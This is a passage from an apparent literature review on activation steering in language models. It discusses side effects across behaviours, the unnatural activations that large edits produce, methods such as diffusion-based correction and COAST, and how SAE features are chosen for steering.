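Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the same problem with steering directions that don't come from SAEs. They computed a direction for each of 67 behaviours, such as concision or refusal, by subtracting the average activation for prompts that suppress the behaviour from the average for prompts that express it. A second language model scored the steered outputs on all 67 behaviours. In the three models tested, steering one behaviour changed on average 22 to 33 of the other 66 (33% to 50%).

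Steering effects between pairs of features were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

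### Poor features or poor steering

A side effect may come from the edit itself. A large edit can create an activation that the model would never produce on its own, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the concept. This is a reasonable concern for Mueller and colleagues' test, which used a factor of five.

Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on one billion activations to learn what normal activations look like (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026). After steering an activation, they added noise to it and used the diffusion model to remove the noise, which moved the activation back towards the normal range. For 500 SAE features in Llama-8B, this gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering in a straight line, and found that following the curve on which the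 model's activations lie kept its predictions closer to the target. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes COAST, a method that keeps the steering direction but looks for the least disruptive edit along it.

The choice of features and strengths also matters. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that SAEs steer worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, but it still did worse than prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining similar features, as we might expect if one concept is spread over several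 features.

These results show that the method explains some of the weak steering. They don't show that better methods make features selective, because Luo and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen scored the target concept and the quality of the text but didn't measure the effect on other concepts. Ong and colleagues' tests suggest that unnatural activations don't fully explain the side effects, which remained when they limited the strength to the range in which the text did not degenerate. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant side effect.

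Steering can control a model's output without identifying the variable that the model itself relies on. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors in which a direction combined a component that correlated with a concept but did not affect the output with a normally inactive component that did. Changing the activation along this direction changed the answer through a route that the model did not ordinarily use.
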